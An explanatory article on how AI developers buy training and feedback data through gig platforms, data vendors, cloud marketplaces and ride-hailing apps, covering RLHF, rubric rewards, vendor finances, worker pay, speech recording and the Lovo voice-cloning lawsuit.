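# Gig platforms as suppliers of AI training and feedback data

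## What gig platforms supply to AI developers

Gig platforms are websites through which companies hire people for short jobs without taking them on as employees. AI developers use these sites, and firms that recruit similarly, to buy material that people have to make, such as recorded speech, labels for images and text, sample answers, and judgements about chatbot responses. The developers train AI models on most of this material and use the rest to test them. The people who do this work, called data workers, are usually remote contractors paid by the task or by the hour.

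Gig platforms often sell AI developers workers' choices between two chatbot replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used such choices. A worker typed a request to a chatbot, read two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that reply, and the worker's next message produced two more. Anthropic's datasets contained about 162,000 choices, including some 44,000 from a companion task in which workers tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply. The company then trained a second model to predict which reply a worker would pick, and used its predictions to score the chatbot's answers during further training, which shifted the chatbot towards answers that scored well. About 20 prolific workers had supplied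 most of the early data, so a very small group's preferences influenced how the assistant answers everyone.

### Who picks the worker and who sets the price

A crowdwork platform splits work into small tasks and offers them to a large pool of contractors. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where clients posted tasks with a price and workers competed for them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *AI's Somewhat Hidden Secret*, clients were responsible for any vetting of workers, and Amazon did not get involved in pay rates. Prolific, a smaller crowdwork platform, vets workers itself and, at the time of that comparison, required clients to pay at least $8 an hour.

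On a freelancing marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr, the client hires a specific person for an agreed job and negotiates the price with them. This seems to suit slower, more careful work. Bai and colleagues hired on both MTurk and Upwork and found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But the MTurk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

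A data vendor sells finished data. The developer specifies what it wants, and the vendor finds the workers, sets their pay and delivers the results. Even a fairly small contract for preference data can cost about $500,000, according to an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The contract price may not directly determine what workers are paid. *Humans in the AI loop*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that former employees of the vendor Scale AI described something like surge pricing, in which pay varied with the number of available workers and the urgency of the job.

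The businesses don't fit neatly into these categories. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, separates Upwork and Fiverr from sites that hand out tiny tasks. Rahman and Sultana's (2025) *Digital Labor*, a review of 143 papers, lists Upwork alongside MTurk as a crowdsourcing platform. A vendor can also own a crowdwork platform, as Scale AI did with Remotasks. For tracing a piece of data, a platform's category matters less than who chose the worker, because whoever chose the worker is most likely to know who did the job.

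### What the workers make

A chatbot is first trained to predict what comes next in huge quantities of raw text, much of it from the web. Data workers contribute little at this stage. Most of their work comes later, when the developer trains the model to do what people ask. Other kinds of AI, such as speech recognition or a self-driving car's vision system, may depend on labelled data from the start.

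| Product | What the worker does | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recordings | Reads a script aloud or talks freely; somebody may then transcribe it | Training of models that recognise or generate speech |
| Annotations | Adds labels, transcripts or corrections to existing data | Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the labels |
| Written example answers | Writes the reply a good assistant would give | Fine-tuning, a further round of training after the raw text |
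| Preference data | Picks or ranks answers from one or more models | Training of a reward model, which then guides the main model |
| Rubrics | Lists the criteria that a good answer to a task must meet | Scoring of answers during reinforcement learning, or in tests |
| Tests of finished models | Compares or grades answers from trained models | After training, or between rounds of it |

Bai and colleagues had workers chat with two versions of the assistant at once, and used their choices between the two both to rank the versions and as training data. A developer may therefore be relying on one group of workers both to train the model and to judge how well it has learned.

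### RLHF, step by step

Preference data matters mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and unusually detailed account of how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, an earlier model that was good at continuing text but not very good at following instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to provide the human feedback.

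The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set contained about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was a sensible starting point for the later steps.

Next, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

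It then trained the reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the model until answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers.

Finally, the main model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the main model towards those that scored well. OpenAI also penalised the main model for moving too far from its earlier version, because a model trained too hard to raise its score can end up writing answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't. A developer can repeat the whole cycle with fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did roughly every week for about five weeks.

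Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to score all the answers that training requires. Once trained on a modest amount of paid human judgement, the model can score as many answers as needed, so the workers' judgements, including their mistakes, affect the scores of far more answers than they rated themselves.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the full-size GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, although they came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model learned the preferences of a "specific group of people (mostly our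 labelers and researchers)", not human values in general.

### Why developers also buy rubrics

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. People still try to put these intuitions into rules by writing rubrics, because a preference records which answer won but not why.

In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check an answer directly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that many other tasks have no single answer to check against. For these, the developer pays an expert in the field to list the criteria a good answer should meet. During training, another AI model, the judge, checks which criteria each answer meets. The training system then combines the results into one score, commonly by adding up the points. *RUBAS* (2026)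 lists medicine and science among the fields where researchers have tried this approach.

In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with a rubric of about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. On the remaining prompts, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This modest gain is probably slightly overstated, since the researchers used the same prompts to pick the best of ten snapshots of the model. Grading cost about $12 for the whole run, which applied each training rubric to around 40 answers without anyone going back to the experts. If developers can reuse a few hours of a specialist's work this many times, it is easier to see why they will pay specialist rates for it.

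### From Mechanical Turk to hired professionals

MTurk grew out of an internal Amazon system that let many people work at once on tasks that were easy for humans but hard to automate. According to IEEE Spectrum, Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to other companies, and the public marketplace opened in 2005. Businesses and researchers used it for tasks such as transcribing audio and captioning images. Amazon's slogan for it was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence".

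ImageNet, a vast collection of labelled photographs, showed what such a workforce could do for AI. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk by two of its creators, describes how the amount of labelling required nearly stopped the project. The team had 40,000 categories and wanted 10,000 candidate images for each, with about three people checking every image. At two images a second, one person working without sleep would need 19 years. The team first tried students. They also considered having software do part of the labelling, but that would have limited the dataset's quality to that of the best algorithms of the day. Their third attempt was MTurk, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted the images between 2007 and 2010. The collection reached 15 million images. *ImageNet* (Deng et al., 2009) described the collection scheme to other researchers.

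ImageNet then became the basis of a yearly contest, and in 2012 a neural network did so well with the data that much of the field changed direction. The contest's error rate for classifying images fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. Li and Deng give neural networks and graphics chips part of the credit. The labels from the 49,000 workers were also important, and the talk lists the workers among the contributors.

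Chatbots changed what developers wanted from people. ImageNet workers answered questions that had a right answer, such as whether a picture showed a German shepherd, while the contractors of 2022 said which of several replies they liked better, and often there was no right answer. By about 2025, developers were finding that these ratings had limits too. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), chatbots that had learned from ratings sounded clever but were still not dependable enough for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. Developers began creating tests for other occupations and paid professionals to write the criteria.

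The change made some vendors very valuable. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiter that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, and switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), an announcement by Mercor's chief executive, put the figure at $20 billion in November 2026. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that recruiters now offer some specialists $100 an hour or more.

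Amazon tried in 2018 to reposition MTurk as a source of labels for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. The company stopped taking new customers in July 2026 and closed the site on September 30. Kauffman (2026), who had worked on the site full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up.

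TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* treats the closure as a sign that the work has moved to specialist firms rather than disappeared. That seems right, but a company's valuation reflects what investors expect of its future and doesn't measure how many hours of work are done. The newer vendors also sell more than the knowledge of lawyers and bankers. A Mercor worker whom 凤凰网 calls by the pseudonym Katya had a second project there that was much like the rating jobs of 2022. She graded conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English, partly on whether the tone was right.

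### Hidden from whom?

Writers on the subject often call this labour invisible, which is true in a few different ways and false in others.

Workers may not know who the data is for. On her first Mercor project, Katya wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Her managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge in which Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Some did not know what they were teaching a machine to do, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

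The public sees even less. According to the same account, neither Remotasks nor Scale AI mentioned the other on its website. Casilli prefers the phrase "inconspicuous production" to "invisible work" because people can see much of this activity without recognising it as work, as when someone picks out the objects in a picture to prove they are not a robot. His phrase covers unpaid users as well as paid contractors, so it is broader than the trade in data, but it fits that trade too. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in their 2022 technical papers which sites they had hired on and roughly how many people did the work, so the information was public but easy to miss.

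A developer that pays for human judgement may unknowingly get a machine's. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 Swiss study which estimated that up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI models to complete their tasks. That figure is the upper end of an estimate for a single platform, so it should not be applied to the whole trade. Close contact with workers probably reduces this risk. Anthropic kept in touch with its regular workers on Slack and by email, and OpenAI answered its contractors' questions in a shared chat room. A developer that buys finished files from a vendor has to trust the vendor about who made them, unless the contract gives it some way to check.

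## How an order passes from an AI developer to a worker

An order for training data usually starts with a team at an AI developer that wants a model to get better at something, such as understanding a dialect or checking a contract. One or more companies may sit between that team and the person who makes the data. Each company knows its own customers and suppliers but may know little about anyone else in the chain.

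### The steps of an order

The developer first writes a specification of what data it wants, how much, in which languages and from what sort of person. It usually adds guidelines on what counts as a good item. It then places the order with one data vendor or splits it between several.

The vendor turns the specification into a project and writes the page where workers will see the task. It may subcontract part of the job to a firm with workers in the right country. It may also recruit under a different brand, as Scale AI did with Remotasks. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid as subsidiaries of Surge AI, so a worker could do Surge projects without seeing Surge's name.

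Workers usually don't see the client's name on a task. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, draws on a year spent mapping these platforms and reports that projects very commonly carry only a nickname or a brief description. On the vendor Telus's platform, a project called "Spoofy Doo" offered Egyptians $50 for videos that imitated security camera footage. Google is one of Telus's biggest clients, but that doesn't show it ordered the videos, and a worker would have had to guess who did.

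Some workers would care a great deal about who ultimately uses their work. Dias cites an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into gig workers in Africa who had unknowingly helped the US military. The vendor Appen was one of the suppliers to a secret unit called Big Safari.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their specifications confidential. A specification shows what a model is bad at and what its developer plans to fix next, which competitors would like to know.

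Instructions can also change along the way. The vendor has to rewrite the developer's guidelines so that a stranger can follow them quickly, perhaps in another language, and the worker never sees what the vendor leaves out. Workers have to send questions back through the same companies, so a worker with an unusual case may guess instead. OpenAI avoided some of these problems with a shared chat room for its InstructGPT contractors. Dias found that Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen lacked adequate guidelines and often asked ChatGPT to help classify the posts. Other workers organised groups to share instructions for their tasks. In cases like these, workers may end up following a colleague's or a chatbot's interpretation of the task.

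The vendor then collects the finished work, checks it and delivers it to the developer. According to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, workers on crowdwork platforms get paid for a task only if the client approves the result. The developer may also run its own tests. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language feature *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that developers in China have begun to run ablations, training a model with and without some of the data to see whether the data helped, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Such tests can reveal a bad batch, but not whether the worker, the vendor or the original specification was at fault.

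### Which vendors supply which companies

Silva's article presents a 2026 mapping of this network by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies. SOMO searched media reports, trade union statements and company publications for firms that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found at least 30. Amazon had links to 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

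At least nine of the 30 suppliers must therefore work for more than one of those three competing companies. Dias notes that Appen works for all five companies except Google.

Twenty of the suppliers have their headquarters in the US, but many recruit worldwide, and much of the work takes place in countries with lower wages and weaker protections.

SOMO used only public sources, so its count is a minimum, and Silva says the list is probably incomplete. The count also doesn't measure how much each client buys, since a small trial and a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars each count as one link. Amazon may lead partly because it leaves more evidence in public, for example by recommending vendors to its cloud customers. SOMO looked at only five companies, so some of the largest buyers are missing. The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, names OpenAI and Anthropic among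 that vendor's top customers.

Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used, and Scale AI did not confirm to SOMO that it worked for Amazon.

### Buying through a cloud provider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also sellers. They rent out computing power and refer their cloud customers to companies that supply human labour.

In 2020 Amazon introduced Augmented AI, a service that lets cloud customers build human work into their machine learning systems. Customers could use Mechanical Turk while it was open, or choose a vendor from Amazon's online marketplace, such as Cogito, iMerit or Quadrant. Amazon checks these vendors' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that it checks working conditions.

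Google offers human evaluation of AI models through Labelbox, which runs the crowdwork platform Alignerr. Google invested in Labelbox in 2019 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft's marketplace recommends labelling services from iSoftStone and Quadrant.

Microsoft also hosts its own crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which connects to vendors including Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. A worker can sign up with one of these vendors and do the task on a Microsoft system. This may make it easier than usual for the worker to guess who the client is, though the guess could still be wrong.

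These services let a business or public body that has never dealt with a data vendor order human judgements from the cloud provider whose servers it rents. The provider becomes one more company between the client and the worker.

### Drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies have an obvious advantage as data suppliers, since they already have millions of contractors with phones.

Uber's data business, Uber AI Solutions, sells labelling and other data services to outside companies. In late 2024 it launched a web platform to recruit people in more than 20 countries for work such as coding and translation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Uber launches data tasks as option for some U.S. drivers* (2025), it then added simpler jobs to its driver app after a test in India. Drivers could record themselves narrating a scenario in various languages, or upload a restaurant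 menu. Fortune (2025) reported that a menu paid up to $1. Particle.news' *Uber Launches U.S. Pilot Paying Drivers for AI-Training Microtasks* adds that Uber will not disclose details of the clients but has promised not to use the data for its own driverless car programmes.

DoorDash followed in March 2026 with Tasks, an app that paid couriers to film themselves washing dishes or folding clothes, or to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish. Claims Journal's *DoorDash’s New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the footage would help evaluate DoorDash's own AI models and those of partners in retail, insurance, hospitality and technology. DoorDash's sales page for businesses, *Put 8 million Dashers to work for your business*, also advertises the collection of AI training data. A courier's footage may therefore be used to test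 models, train them, or both.

The same page cites more than two million completed tasks, but these include jobs such as photographing shop shelves, so the number doesn't measure DoorDash's output of AI data. At launch, couriers in California, New York City, Seattle and Colorado could not use the app, according to Cyber Daily. Instacart has made similar moves.

In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) argues that this is less new than the announcements suggest, because Uber has extracted data from its drivers for years and has merely decided to start paying for it. This is a fair point about trip records, but a recording that a driver makes for an unnamed outside company is a different product and can contain more personal information, including the driver's voice.

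### Why developers buy the work

Developers could employ all these people themselves, and there are several reasons why they mostly don't.

AI developers use vendors rather than hiring workers directly partly because their needs change quickly. A developer might want thousands of hours of speech in one language in the spring and legal reasoning in the autumn, and few employees could do both. Appen has told investors that its big customers "can rapidly shift their spending priorities". That freedom is a problem for Appen, but it is much of what the customers are paying for. Recruiting in dozens of countries also takes time, and a vendor can spread that effort over many clients.

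Buying from vendors also puts legal distance between the developer and the worker. When data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and pointed to the vendors. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist whom Dias interviewed, calls outsourcing a strategy to disconnect workers from the final client. It is hard to know how much this matters to developers, since the practical reasons for buying might be enough by themselves.

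Meta has tried having its own employees label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company drafted elite engineers into the work, and that the 6,500-person unit was soon in open revolt. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta already owned nearly half of Scale AI by then, so it presumably wanted something from its own engineers that it thought it couldn't easily buy. Their reaction suggests another reason to outsource, which is that people hired to build AI systems may not want to label data for them.

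### How large the vendors are

The biggest vendors are private companies, so most figures come from leaks, fundraising or the companies' own statements. Scale AI gave its revenue to Forbes, which published it in *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). The Surge AI figure, from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), is the least certain of the three, although SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, had also put Surge's revenue above $1 billion a year.

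| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion in November 2026 | The Information; Foody |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | Up to $30 billion in 2025 fundraising talks | Moreau |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion in 2025 | More than $29 billion in 2025 | Forbes; The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Mercor is growing so fast that its revenue figures vary widely with the period they cover. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that its annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June. That is about $167 million for the month, compared with an average of about $102 million a month for the first half of the year. The research firm Sacra estimates that the annualised figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

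These gross figures also include everything that clients pay. Contractors receive 60–70% of the amount billed, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. A vendor that counts revenue this way will look larger than a software company that keeps most of what it earns.

Estimates of the whole market may be unreliable. Silva cites a forecast that revenue from data work will reach $10.2 billion by 2034. Mercor's annualised revenue in June plus Surge's and Scale's 2025 revenue already comes to about $4.4 billion. Either the forecast covers a narrower set of services or it is probably much too low.

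There are also many smaller firms, such as Handshake AI, which finds its experts through an academic network. The business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Some customers are outside the US. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites Forbes reporting that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms.

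### What a few large buyers do to prices

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Other vendors also depend heavily on one or a few clients. Silva found single clients that accounted for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. The clients use several vendors and can move work between them. Telus lists the loss of major contracts as a serious business risk and notes that clients may push for lower prices.

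Since worker pay is Mercor's biggest cost, the company would find it hard to accept lower prices from its clients without paying workers less. The same is probably true of most vendors. Workers have even less bargaining power than vendors because there are so many of them. Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are getting paid to train models, but The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, less than 1% of that network. Different people work on different days, so the share of active workers is higher. Even so, Mercor seems to have plenty of replacements for anyone who asks for more money, at least where the work doesn't need a rare skill.

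Pay for the same task can vary by country. Dias found one project that asked workers for ten photos and ten short videos of their identity documents. It paid $25 in the US, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. Since the effort was the same, the rates seem to reflect what people in each country would accept.

The $100 an hour offered to some specialists suggests that rare skills do bring better terms. Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, an average of at least $133 for each contractor it pays, but that average doesn't show how many hours they worked or how much more a surgeon earns than someone grading chatbot conversations.

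Some buyers are also paying high prices for scarce data. 虎嗅网 reports quotes in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behavior in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. A client that buys 10,000 of the cheaper records would spend 10 to 30 million yuan. Such clients have started asking whether the data is worth the price.

Mercor expects to keep more of what its clients pay. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractor pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If the margin reaches 56%, contractors will receive less than half of what clients pay. Their hourly pay wouldn't necessarily fall, because Mercor also plans to sell more simulated software for AI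 agents to practise on, and it may be able to sell the same simulation more than once.

It is therefore plausible that ordinary workers are paid less because a few clients buy most of the work. The size of this effect has rarely been measured directly, so the best evidence comes from what happened when big clients left.

### Google leaves Appen

Appen's workers helped train the Google model now called Gemini. In 2023, US workers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and a campaign backed by the Alphabet Workers Union. In 2024, Google announced it was ending its contract with Appen.

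Google told the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing suggests that the pay rise may have been the real reason, and Dias mentions the two events together. But Silva's longer account contains no direct evidence of Google's motive, and a large company might reorganise its suppliers for many other reasons.

Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and losing it forced Appen to cut $13.5 million in costs and lay off at least 100 direct employees. It is unknown how many contractors lost work. They had raised their pay by 45% before Google took the project elsewhere, which is a discouraging example for anyone thinking of organising at another vendor.

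### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Weinberg reported in *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* that the money would go to Scale's existing shareholders and that its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would take a top job at Meta.

Meta's stake was awkward for Scale's other clients because a competitor now owned nearly half of a company that handled their specifications. Google quickly moved to cut ties, reportedly to keep its strategy, priorities and data away from Meta. Google had reportedly brought in $150 million, around 20% of Scale's revenue. Other clients also left or paused their projects. Meta's stake may not have been their only concern, since clients also had questions about how securely Scale stored training documents, according to CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment*.

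A month after the deal, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ended work with 500 contractors. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, current and former contractors described lower pay and fewer tasks. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to contractors' earnings or opportunities. Business Insider spoke to only five contractors, too few to settle whether the investment affected them, although fewer tasks would be expected after large clients leave.

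Scale's revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025. But Forbes reports that the company moved investment from data labelling to building AI applications for large companies and governments, so total revenue doesn't reliably show how much work remained for data workers. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs in the team that serves AI labs. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was still investing in that business.

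Losing a large client doesn't always do a vendor serious damage. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach there in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, but Mercor's revenue kept growing because the other labs were buying so much. In a growing market, a vendor can replace a client fairly quickly, but its contractors still have to wait for the next project, which may require different skills.

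Meta's purchase was unusually large, but other clients also own stakes in their suppliers. Silva counts at least nine more data companies that have taken investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Nvidia also joined Mercor's latest funding round. These stakes somewhat weaken the argument from legal distance, since a part-owner can less easily deny responsibility for how a vendor treats its workers.

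### The vendors' defence

The vendors reject much of this criticism. Scale told SOMO that its contractors choose when and how much they work, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Appen said that its new pay rates guarantee all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and that people on sensitive projects can get wellness support on demand. Amazon referred to its supply chain standards, which require safe conditions and respectful treatment.

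Flexibility benefits some people. An Uber driver who records a few sentences while parked has little to lose, especially as the app shows the expected time and pay in advance. Flexibility is worth less to somebody who depends on a platform for most of their income, because they can choose their hours only when tasks are available.

The minimum wage claim is harder to judge because, when pay is per task, the hourly figure depends on how long the company thinks a task takes and whether it counts unpaid time. Silva cites a 2025 report by the news site Equal Times on workers in the Philippines who labelled data through Scale for Google's self-driving car division. The workers said they earned less than the legal minimum.

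Independent checks cover only a small part of the industry. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, has assessed four of SOMO's 30 suppliers. All four scored below 5 out of 10, and only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale calls the assessment too subjective in key areas. That may be true of some criteria, but whether a company guarantees the minimum wage is a fairly factual question, and a vendor could support its answer by publishing workers' hours and earnings.

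## How speech and voice recordings are collected

Speech is one of the easier kinds of data to order because almost anyone with a phone can record it. Some Uber drivers supply it by narrating scenarios, and some DoorDash couriers by chatting in Spanish. Speech is also unusually personal, since software can now copy a person's voice well enough to make the person seem to say anything.

### What speech systems need

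A speech recogniser turns audio into text. To train one, a developer usually needs many recordings with accurate transcripts, so the model can learn which sounds go with which words. The recordings should come from many people and cover a range of accents, microphones and background noise. If most of the speakers share one accent, the recogniser will probably make more mistakes with speakers who have other accents.

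Speech generators need cleaner recordings than speech recognizers do, ideally made in a quiet room by someone who can keep the same tone for hours. Scripts work well for this because the developer already knows the words and can choose sentences that cover all the sounds of a language. But people tend to sound less natural when they read aloud, so developers who want a voice assistant to hold a conversation also need unscripted speech, in which people hesitate, laugh and interrupt each other. In some jobs, speakers act out emotions, or a second worker labels the emotions in an ordinary conversation.

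Free conversation takes more work to prepare. Somebody has to transcribe it or correct a machine's transcript. When two people talk at the same time, their voices are hard to separate unless the vendor recorded each speaker on a separate channel. Vendors also sell recordings of conversations between three or more people, which developers use to train models to work out who is speaking.

### From script to finished file

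For a recording job, the client's specification also covers accents and sound quality. The vendor writes scripts or picks conversation topics, then recruits people, often after listening to a short sample. Workers record at home or in a studio, perhaps with an app that shows them one sentence at a time. Software can catch some faults immediately, such as distortion or a long silence, but a person may still need to listen for misread words. The worker repeats any bad takes. The vendor then matches each recording with its transcript, adds details such as the speaker's accent and type of microphone, and sends everything to the client.

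Recording a single voice can take weeks. The Recording Club, a studio in Los Angeles, asks applicants for a four-and-a-half-minute reading and invites the best to a paid 90-minute session. Those it chooses record 50 hours of audio, in about three sessions a week for five to six weeks. They typically earn about $6,510, made up of $30 per hour of work and a licensing fee. Fifty hours is far more audio than an advertisement or most audiobooks would need, but it would suit a company building a voice generator.

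### Three uses that need different permission

A client can use the same recording in at least three ways, and a person who is happy with one use may object to another.

If the client is training a recogniser, users of the finished product never hear the speaker's voice, so the speaker mainly needs to consent to companies storing, sharing and training on the recording. Privacy is the obvious worry, especially when the conversation was personal.

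A general voice generator is trained on recordings of many speakers and can then produce speech in voices that may not belong to any of them. The people recorded should at least know that the model will produce speech. This matters a great deal to voice actors, who may be helping to build a system that competes with them for work.

Cloning copies one person's voice, so the speaker needs to agree to much more, including who may use the copy, for what purposes, for how long and at what price. Some people agree willingly. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes an artist who receives nearly $5,000 a month from AI companies after one day of recording. She presumably earns much more than most, but continuing payments make sense because a clone can be used indefinitely.

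A clean recording of someone reading a script could serve all three purposes, and nobody can tell from the audio which ones the speaker agreed to. The client has to keep a record of which uses the speaker permitted and respect those limits.

### The voices sold as Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings to strangers on Fiverr and allege that they later found copies of their voices on sale. In May 2024 they sued Lovo, which sold computer-generated voice-overs by subscription. The federal judge's *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) takes its facts from the actors' complaint and presumes them true, as judges must at this early stage. No court has found that the events happened as the actors describe.

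Sage's buyer contacted her in October 2019 under the name "tomlsg". The actors allege that this was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the buyer replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, that only people inside the company would hear them and that they would "not require rights of any sort". She asked whether anyone would broadcast them and got the same answer. She delivered the recordings, and Lovo paid her $400.

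In May 2020 another anonymous buyer, "User25199087", hired Lehrman. Lovo's lawyers later identified this person as a Lovo employee. The buyer said the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked the buyer to guarantee that they would not use the scripts for anything else, and to confirm that nobody would rearrange the words for another purpose. The buyer agreed to both, and Lehrman delivered the work for $1,200.

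The actors found out in July 2023, when they listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow", and the actors allege that it was the default voice in Lovo's software, Genny. They also found a voice called "Sally Coleman" that sounded like Sage. According to the complaint, Lovo had played Sage's real voice alongside the copy in a 2020 pitch to investors and then posted the presentation on YouTube.

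When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company confirmed it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings. It said its use was "fully permissioned", that the voices were unpopular and had earned negligible sales, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors dispute this and allege that both voices remained available.

Lovo's confirmation was very useful to the actors because people who suspect that a company has copied their voice often struggle to prove which recordings it used.

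### What the judge decided

Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025 the judge dismissed most of the federal claims but allowed the main claims under New York law to continue.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could amount to a written contract |
| New York publicity law | Survived | The law covers digital copies of a living person's voice |
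| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo allegedly promised its customers rights that it did not have |
| Copyright: Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of it to promote itself |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain how training worked |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations |
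| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were mainly a product, and Lovo had advertised them as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's publicity law takes the place of these claims |

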